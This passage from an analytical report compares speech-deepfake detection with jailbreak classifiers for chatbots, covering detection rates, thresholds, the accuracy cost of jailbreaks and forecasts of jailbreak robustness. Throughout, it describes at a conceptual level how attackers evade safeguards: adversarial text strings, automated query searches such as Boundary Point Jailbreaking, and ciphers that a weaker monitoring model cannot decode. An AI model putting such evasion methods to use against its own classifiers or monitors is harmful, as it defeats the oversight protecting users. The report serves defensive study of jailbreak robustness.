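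The rise could well be steeper for a commercial product. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the team sampled according to their popularity on a website, so the same few kept recurring. None of the attackers adapted to the detector, either.

In both fields, a detector can fail to recognise a known attack after a small change. *Spoofing attack augmentation* (2023) reports that some spoofing detectors treat fakes from a known speech generator as an entirely different attack after someone merely retrains the generator. Tehabsim and colleagues found something similar with 850 harmful requests that ended in strings of odd text from a published attack. One detector, protecting Meta's open model Llama 3, caught 97% of the requests without the strings but 0.7% with them.

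The same strings made almost no difference when that detector protected Mistral, another open model. On three of the four models, a simple filter for improbable text caught every prompt from the original published attack. An attack that one detector almost always misses can therefore be easy for another to catch. Wang and colleagues likewise found that no ASVspoof 5 entry was consistently best across all attack types.

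Attackers can also combine methods. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* warns that chaining several stages of synthesis can produce hybrid traces, a problem that gradually adding training data cannot solve. FAR.AI's jailbreak building blocks pose much the same problem.

The winning detector of 2019 handled nearly all its unseen attacks, and so did Anthropic's original classifiers in their test on unseen techniques, so detectors don't always fail on unfamiliar attacks. The lesson that carries over to jailbreaks is that a good score on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will do on unfamiliar ones.

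### Old attacks

The old speech program MaryTTS was hard for detectors to catch in 2015 and again in 2024, when the training data contained nothing like it. Old jailbreaks can work too, as UK AISI showed when it applied a public one in 10 minutes.

Fixing one weakness can even make a detector worse at catching other known attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with a stored set of examples. They replaced 200 of its harmful examples with examples of an attack it kept missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of 11 other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the target attack itself fell, and average detection of the others dropped from 47% to under 10%. Swapping in 200 ordinary harmful examples instead lowered that average only to 42%, so most of the drop came from the choice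 of examples.

However, developers can easily store old jailbreaks, which are only text, and train on them again. The best-defended systems seem to resist old attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, against Anthropic's deployed classifier, and most of them hardly ever got through. Old attacks are probably dangerous mainly when a developer never blocked them or left them out when retraining.

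### Thresholds

In both fields, a threshold set on one kind of data can fail on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set their jailbreak detector's threshold on curated prompts, and it blocked far too many prompts from real users. Resetting it on real users' prompts fixed this, but the detector then caught fewer attacks. When it guarded Llama 2, its average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57%. Even a small change in the threshold can greatly affect detection. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, the detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the wrongful-block rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

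A company that runs a popular chatbot has an advantage here because it can set thresholds on its own traffic. Anthropic's classifiers have also drifted toward flagging less, which spares users. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and both flagged less than that on production traffic, possibly because WildChat contains a larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat prompts.

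A bank could also test its threshold on its own calls before acting on the scores, so this advantage is not peculiar to chatbots.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained models brought the largest improvement in speech anti-spoofing, and developers of jailbreak classifiers already rely on them. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 after training on about a quarter of the data, and more data did not improve it. Those activations evidently contain much of the information a classifier needs.

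The lesson carries over, but defenders have already applied it, so they cannot expect adopting pretrained models to bring another jump like the one in speech in 2022. Better pretrained models could bring further gains, but they may also help attackers. UK AISI warns that a more capable chatbot can be easier to attack if users can communicate with it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

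Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and the second classifier in Anthropic's production system is built on Haiku 4.5. Attackers may not be able to exploit this gap, because a classifier can learn to flag text it cannot decode, and the probe uses the larger model's activations. Spoofing detectors avoid this problem because they don't need to understand the words.

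### Traces and content

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* points out that a spoofing detector looks for signs of how a recording was made. A fake need not contain such signs, and better generators may erase them. Meanwhile, neural codecs are adding similar signs to genuine speech, and Wang and colleagues note that neural speech enhancement may do the same.

An attacker who wants weapons instructions from a chatbot has to end up with usable instructions. Whatever the jailbreak, the exchange must contain the harmful content in some form, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange should always have something to detect. This is the best reason to expect jailbreak defence to hold up better over time than speech anti-spoofing.

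But a classifier can miss harmful content. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* examines whether defending against jailbreaks becomes manageable if a chatbot only has to withhold help with making a bomb. Popular defences, including input and output classifiers, were inadequate even for this. The team's own classifier, designed for this subject, did better in some respects but also failed.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

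Attackers can also ask for the answer in a disguised form and decode it afterwards. The chatbot then has to solve the problem and maintain the disguise at once, which may make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure the loss like this:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Weapons instructions are hard to grade, so the researchers mostly used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack.

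Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. The model normally scored 74.2%. Under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%, which gives jailbreak taxes of 56% and 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first jailbreak therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. A novice who cannot tell good answers from bad ones would get little reliable help with the first jailbreak.

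Cunningham and colleagues did not find this reassuring. They argued that because the loss differed so much between two jailbreaks, attackers could probably find others that spoil the answers less.

Later results support this. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science tests. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. More capable models were better at keeping up a disguise while solving the problem.

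The most worrying result concerns Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a question past a classifier. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts through to the three models guarded by Anthropic's classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse. The attack also leaves the question unchanged, so the classifier missed harmful requests in plain language.

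These figures come only from one company's models and harmless multiple-choice questions, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on lost capability when arguing that a model is safe. UK AISI's results support this advice, since its universal jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

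In both speech spoofing and jailbreaking, getting past a defence can make the attack's output worse. In ASVspoof 5, the filters that fooled detectors also made the fakes sound less natural. For jailbreaks, this loss of quality appears to be shrinking as models improve.

### Feedback to the attacker and the defender

A caller who tries a fake voice on a bank learns only whether it worked, and the bank can lock the account after a few failures. A chatbot user can send thousands of prompts and see what happens to each. Boundary Point Jailbreaking exploits this by using the results of repeated queries, without access to the classifier's workings. Zhu and colleagues got 135 candidate texts from a single run against Anthropic's classifiers.

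The company can see every request and answer in a search like this, and it can ban accounts that probe its safeguards. Bans delay attackers and cost them money, but attackers can open new accounts, and the red-teaming results do not show how much bans slow them down.

The company can also run an experiment on a suspicious prompt, which a bank cannot do with a suspicious recording. Piet and colleagues' method starts when a prompt has produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the wording around it, and the system inserts ten other harmful requests into the same wording. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the wording is probably a reusable jailbreak. At a 1% wrongful-block rate, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while a regularly retrained detector missed 0.2%. However, the check found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector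 missed.

### Speed of updates

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own classifications of the latest prompts as labels. This cut the share of attacks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly blocked, and human labels did no better. They point out that developers can update a separate classifier much more often than the chatbot itself, whose refusal training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks.

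Speech researchers can also retrain quickly, but only after they have recordings of the new fakes. The weekly method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023, so last week's detector could still recognise most of this week's attacks. But the detector would mislabel a completely new technique, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake.

### Requests with innocent and harmful uses

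Spoofing detection usually has a right answer, because either the person spoke or a machine produced the voice. But whether a request to a chatbot is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. A student, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may all use the same words to ask how a pathogen spreads.

Judging the answers is also difficult. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a standard grading tool had marked as harmful, and only three passed a stricter test of whether they gave usable help. This difficulty also affects wrongful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifier did.

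A chatbot developer can reduce disputes by focusing on topics with few innocent uses, but a bank cannot do the same because it cannot decide that some cloned voices are acceptable.

### Guarding the target or the tool

A bank's detector checks every caller, so freely available speech generators make detection harder but do not let an attacker avoid the check. A jailbreak classifier, however, protects only the chatbot it is attached to. Someone who cannot get past it can switch to an open-weight model with similar capabilities and remove that model's safeguards.

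Speech has no real counterpart to this weakness. Filtering the training data might help with open-weight models. UK AISI reports early evidence that leaving out certain harmful material can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely this can work.

### Errors in a million legitimate uses

Teams later retested four of their ASVspoof 5 detectors, and the best had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.3%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it blocks 3.3% of genuine speech. Anthropic's production classifier flagged 0.05% of all traffic, including any real attacks, a rate 66 times lower. The table applies these two rates and two others to a million legitimate uses.

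| System and setting | Wrongful-block rate | Wrongful blocks per million | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing detector at its EER, ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 33,000 | 3.3% |
| Same detector at its EER, In-the-Wild | 13.4% | 134,000 | 13.4% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues' best result for an internal detector, with a 1% limit | 1% | 10,000 | 58% on average |
| Anthropic's production classifier | At most 0.05% | At most about 500 | Unknown on real traffic |

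An operator could set the spoofing detector to block far fewer genuine callers by letting it miss more fakes, so the factor of 66 does not mean that the jailbreak classifier is 66 times better.

A rough calculation shows how many fakes could get through if the operator blocks very little genuine speech. Suppose the scores for genuine and fake speech form two bell curves of equal width. With an EER of 3.3%, the centre of each curve is 1.84 standard deviations from the threshold, so the centres are 3.68 apart. To block only 0.05% of genuine speech, the operator has to move the threshold to 3.29 standard deviations from the centre of the genuine scores. The threshold is then 0.39 from the centre of the fake scores, so about 35% of fakes would get through.

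Real detectors may do worse than this. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector caught considerably fewer attacks of several kinds than such curves predict. The speech retest was also too small to check the estimate, because it had 3,000 genuine recordings and 0.05% of those is only one or two.

Chatbots need a low wrongful-block rate because attacks are rare. If 100 in a million exchanges were attacks, a classifier that missed 3.3% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.3% of legitimate exchanges would catch about 97 attacks and block about 33,000 legitimate exchanges. Only about one block in 340 would be justified. A bank using a speech deepfake detector might tolerate more wrongful blocks if rejected callers can prove their identity another way. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* concludes that every such detector will label some genuine speech as fake,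 so the bank would need that fallback anyway.

### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from speech | Does it transfer to jailbreaks? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on familiar attacks overstate robustness | Yes, although detectors catch some unseen attacks easily | Strong, with tests on new attacks in both fields |
| Old attacks can return | Partly, mainly where developers never blocked them or retrained without them | Moderate, from a few clear cases |
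| Thresholds drift | Yes, but large providers can reset them on their own traffic | Strong for research detectors, limited for commercial ones |
| Large pretrained models help | Yes, but jailbreak classifiers already use them | Strong in speech, moderate for jailbreaks |
| Better fakes may erase what detectors look for | Not directly, because harmful content must survive, but classifiers can still miss it | Moderate, since the argument is sound but attacks have beaten classifiers |
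| Evading a detector spoils the attack | Less and less as models improve | Moderate, from one company's models and harmless questions |
| Defenders must wait for examples of new attacks | Less so, because they can generate text and retrain weekly | Moderate, with little evidence on adaptive attackers |
| A detector works whichever tool the attacker uses | No, because attackers can switch to an unguarded model | Strong |
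| Typical error rates from speech tests | No, because chatbots need far fewer wrongful blocks | Strong on the need, weak on how the two compare at equal settings |

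## Will jailbreak classifiers keep pace with attacks?

People who ask whether jailbreak defence is keeping pace may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Nobody can find a universal jailbreak for a leading model.
2. Finding one keeps getting more expensive.
3. Developers fix jailbreaks faster than attackers find them.
4. Even the least protected leading model is hard to jailbreak.

As of December 2026, testers still find universal jailbreaks, and some leading models take little effort to break. The best-defended models have become harder to break. Developers publish too little about their repairs to show whether they fix jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones.

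### How the four answers differ

Nobody can prove that a model has no universal jailbreak, because a longer search might find one. Testers have found one for most models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. FAR.AI had tried 1,500 fixed combinations on the same model and found none. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Claude Fable 5 is the main exception, with no universal jailbreak known by 30 June 2026, but Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

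The effort needed for a jailbreak has risen unevenly. Davies reports that it took five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six tries at Astra to have the same chance of success as one try at Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to break earlier models. Those tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

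Repairs are harder to assess, because a developer may consider a jailbreak fixed when it still works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who reported two jailbreaks of Claude in July, which Anthropic marked "resolved". In November he tried one of them again with the same prompts, and it worked. This is the researcher's own account. The harmful topics in his wider project included petrol bombs, which Anthropic's classifiers may not cover, so the failure could lie in the model's refusal training.

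The gap between the strongest and weakest models remains wide. FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5 for about $58, and Timm and colleagues, using random search, found more universal jailbreaks for it than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In Gray Swan's November 2026 public contest with 24 models, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model and 11.4% against the easiest.

### A model of breaks and fixes

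A simple model shows how finding and fixing interact. Call a universal jailbreak that some attacker has found a "break", and call it "open" until the developer blocks it. Attackers find *r* breaks per day on average, and each stays open for an average of *t* days. On average, then, *r* × *t* breaks are open at any moment. If breaks turn up independently, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a probability of exp(−*rt*) that none is open. So:

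chance that at least one break is open = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

Suppose attackers find a break every 60 days and the developer fixes each one in 7 days. Then *rt* is 7/60, or 0.117, and the chance is 11%. The rate *r* is the attackers' total effort divided by the effort that one break requires, so it can rise or fall as both sides improve.

| Scenario | Average time between breaks | Time to fix | Chance that one is open |
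|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 days | 7 days | 11% |
| Ten times the attack effort | 6 days | 7 days | 69% |
| Ten times the effort, and breaks 40 times harder to find | 240 days | 7 days | 3% |

The factor of 40 comes from UK AISI's comparison of two models, and the other inputs are illustrative. In the last scenario, a break is open only 3% of the time, so a developer could fairly say that it was keeping up with repairs. But attackers would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one break in a year, so anyone who expected no universal jailbreaks would probably be wrong.

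The model also shows why the weakest company matters. If four companies each have an independent 11% chance of an open break, an attacker who can use any of the four companies has a 37% chance of finding at least one. If one company never fixes its breaks, the other three companies' efforts make little difference to this attacker.

The formula makes three assumptions that are not quite true: breaks are independent, the rates are constant, and developers eventually find and fix every break.

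Breaks often come in families. If five variants of one idea appear together and a single fix blocks them all, the same average number of breaks produces fewer dangerous periods. With one such family every 300 days, the chance falls from 11% to about 2%. But a fix may leave a variant that works. If attackers find such a variant after half of all fixes, there are on average two breaks for every original one (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the chance rises to 21%. If each fix leaves more than one working variant on average, the number of breaks keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

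The rate of breaks also changes over time, probably rising when a new model comes out and attracts attention. If a break occurred every 20 days for the first 60 days after launch and every 100 days for the next 300, the average would still be one every 60 days, and the average chance of an open break would hardly change, at just under 11%. But in the first two months, the chance would be 30%. To limit the danger, a developer would therefore do well to put most of its repair staff on duty at launch.

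The most doubtful assumption is that developers find and fix every break. The time *t* starts when an attacker finds a break, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If nine breaks in ten last 7 days and the tenth lasts 120, roughly as long as the Claude jailbreak in the Greek report, the average is 18.3 days and the chance of an open break is 26%. If developers instead never discover one break in 20, the undiscovered ones accumulate, and the chance reaches 34% after one year and 51% after two. A few breaks that stay secret can raise the chance more than a slow response to all the others.

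### What automated attackers and defenders would change

Automated attackers mainly raise *r*. One person with a search program can do the work of several people, and the program can start testing variations as soon as a fix appears. It can also combine known tricks, as FAR.AI's toolkit does, without an expert to choose them.

Automated defenders can reduce both *r* and *t*. Before and during the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in units of an older Nvidia chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 to $2 per hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, more than most criminals could spend. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks from an automated red-teamer and retested it on jailbreaks found in earlier tests. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data, so the results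 better indicate how Astra would handle new attacks.

In the model's scenario with ten times the attack effort, the chance of an open break was 69%. It falls to 21% if the developer's own search finds 80% of the breaks before attackers do, to 15% if the developer fixes breaks in one day instead of seven, and to 3% if the developer does both.

Defenders have some advantages when both sides automate the search for jailbreaks. They can search a private copy of the system without risking a ban, and they can see attackers' queries. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses a cheap automated search can find should also be easy to patch. If so, the least protected models would benefit most, provided their developers run such a search.

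An automated search finds only what its designers equipped it to look for. UK AISI's testers still jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, although OpenAI may have run some of its search after those rounds. More automation by attackers and developers may therefore eliminate the easy jailbreaks and leave a smaller number that require a new idea. Developers would then have fewer examples to learn from and might take longer to fix the jailbreaks that remain.

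### Earlier forecasts

Forecasts of jailbreak robustness have tended to be too optimistic. In 2024 Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, said he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. He cited a new defence that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. On the play-money forecasting site Manifold, the question *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* would resolve to yes only if three respected experts declared the problem solved in principle. Near the deadline, traders put the chance at 4%.

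In the discussion under that question, optimists pointed out that three models using related techniques remained unbroken in a Gray Swan contest with about 500 entrants. Another commenter replied that models in this family also refused to explain how to grow roses. Participants agreed that a model made useless by its refusals would not count.

A later Manifold question, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, asks whether a leading model that anyone can download will have been out for a while without researchers publishing a way to break it. The model doesn't have to be perfect, only about as secure as Linux or the Chrome browser. Late in 2025, traders gave this a 51% chance by the start of 2027, 76% by the start of 2029 and 83% by the start of 2030. Very little play money was at stake, so the figures may reflect only a few people's views. The first deadline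 is less than four weeks away, and no open-weight model appears close to meeting the standard.

The question comes from a set by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question. His readers may not be typical, but their overconfidence is a good reason to be wary of narrow forecasts about jailbreaks too.

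A more technical approach is to extrapolate from tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk over many more queries. This makes sense because a few unusual queries can account for most of the risk. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer are together less likely to produce one than a single query with a 1% chance. The method should help developers use a small test to predict failures in a large deployment. Adaptive attackers are harder to predict because they look for queries unlike those in the test.

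### From the speech record to a starting estimate

In all five ASVspoof challenges, at least one attack or recording condition caused serious problems for most of the leading detectors. It was spliced speech in 2015, replay in 2017, the voice converter A17 in 2019 and genuine speech from unfamiliar collections in 2021. In 2024 it was spliced speech again for one group of entries and a natural-sounding text-to-speech system for the other. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the count, so five out of five becomes six out of seven, or an 86% chance that the next challenge will include such a problem.

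That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next generation of jailbreak defences will also have a serious hole. Chatbot attackers can adapt and try thousands of times, so the estimate should rise. It should then come down somewhat, because harmful content has to remain intact when disguised and developers can generate training examples and retrain quickly. Overall, UK AISI's unbroken record of finding universal jailbreaks favours a higher figure.

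Jailbreak classifiers can probably be repaired faster than the speech record suggests. Speech researchers took months to catch up with new kinds of fake, while Anthropic needed at most 19 days to block Amazon's bypass. The speech record is a better guide to the gap between strong and weak defenders. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the middle-ranked entry had 2.6 times the winner's error rate, even though every team had the same training data. AI companies also differ in how much they spend on safeguards, so their results should vary at least as much.

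### Six forecasts through 2028

The probabilities in this table are the author's judgement as of 5 December 2026. "Leading developers" means Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

| Event | Date | Probability | Resolution source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute or the developer reports a universal jailbreak of a model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI released in 2027 | By 31 December 2027 | 95% | System cards, UK AISI publications |
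| FAR.AI lists a universal jailbreak costing under $1,000 for the newest flagship of at least one leading developer | On 31 December 2027 | 70% | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
| UK AISI reports a model that its experts needed at least 70 hours to break, or could not break in that time | By 31 December 2028 | 50% | UK AISI publications |
| A developer or government publicly rates a jailbreak of a released model CJS-3 or higher | By 31 December 2028 | 25% | Developers' and governments' published reports |
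| An independent organisation publishes fix times for at least three leading developers, with a median of 30 days or less | By 31 December 2028 | 20% | The organisation's report |
| An open-weight model meets the standard in the Manifold question | By 31 December 2028 | 3% | Manifold's resolution, checked against published attacks |

The 95% forecast for a new universal jailbreak is based on the 86% figure from speech and UK AISI's record. Three companies will probably release several models in 2027, and a jailbreak of any one of them is enough, even if testers find it before launch. The forecast would most likely fail because testers found jailbreaks but nobody published the fact.

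Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell below $1,000 in FAR.AI's first test. Suppose SpaceXAI has a 65% chance of still being below that level at the end of 2027 and Google has a 35% chance. If the two were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one remained below it. This forecast is lower, at 70%, because regulation or bad publicity could push both companies to improve. They could adopt methods that other developers already use and have described publicly, as Timm and colleagues point out. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. If it stops, this forecast should be void.

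Seventy hours is ten times what UK AISI's experts needed for the harder of the two models in its comparison. Fable 5's resistance to thousands of hours of testing suggests that some models may already meet this standard in at least one area. But UK AISI may stop publishing times in hours, and better automated tools could reduce the time experts need even if safeguards improve. These doubts lower the estimate to an even chance.

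CJS-3 means "high" on the draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise a rating if no quick fix is available, so a jailbreak that exposed a basic weakness in the classifiers could qualify even if its first known use was narrow. Such a jailbreak may well occur by 2028, but the forecast is only 25% because a company has little reason to publish an embarrassing rating and the industry may never adopt the scale.

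The forecast about repair times is 20%, the product of two estimates. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that anyone publishes comparable figures for three developers. If someone does, there is a 60% chance that the median repair time is 30 days or less, because most reported jailbreaks should be easy to add to a classifier's training data. A "no" would therefore probably mean that nobody published the figures, and would be weak evidence that developers were slow.

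The open-weight forecast differs most from the existing market, at 3% against 76% for nearly the same date. Users of an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards. Filtering the training data might remove some dangerous skills, but the market's criteria cover jailbreaks in general, including prompt injection. Researchers would also have to avoid publishing a successful attack on a popular, freely available target.

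Once the dates have passed, anyone can score the forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For example, if UK AISI reports a 70-hour model, the forecast of 50% scores (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything always averages 0.25. If the six probabilities are well judged, their average score should be around 0.15. Six results are too few to establish whether a forecaster is good, particularly as several of these events depend on the same organisations continuing to publish.

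### Is one other field enough?

Speech anti-spoofing is a single field with five challenges, and another field might have given a different starting estimate. The study of adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make software misclassify them, suggests a more pessimistic one. Willison quotes Carlini as saying in 2024 that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and made very little progress, and that language models posed a harder problem.

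Ordinary software security is more encouraging. Attackers keep finding flaws in browsers and operating systems, but developers usually find and fix them soon enough that people can use the software safely enough. Anthropic makes the same comparison but notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Evidence from all three fields suggests that attackers will keep finding holes, so the choice of field hardly affects the 95% forecast. UK AISI's direct tests of chatbots would justify a similar figure even without the speech record. The choice matters a lot for predicting whether repairs can keep the danger low, because evidence from the fields differs on this. Someone who thinks jailbreaks resemble software flaws should expect shorter repair times than someone who thinks they resemble adversarial images. The speech record can't settle this because ASVspoof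 never timed repairs. It most affects the forecast about the weakest model, where it suggests that a large gap between the best and the typical defender is normal.

Two data points do not make a trend. If the expert time needed to break a model kept growing 40-fold every six months, as it did between the two models UK AISI tested, breaking a model three years later would take more than three million years of work. UK AISI warns that its report is not a forecast. The factor of 40 in the break-and-fix model is therefore one scenario for how much harder breaks might become, and the formula works equally well with a factor of 2.

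The later results for GPT-5.6 are also evidence against extrapolating the trend. It came out at least eight months after the newer of UK AISI's two models, so another 40-fold rise would have put the time to break it at 280 hours or more. UK AISI's testers developed some of their universal jailbreaks for it within hours. This suggests that one model's strong result is a poor guide to how long the next will take to break. It doesn't show that defences got worse, because the testers were working on cyber misuse instead of biology, and possibly on a different company's safeguards.
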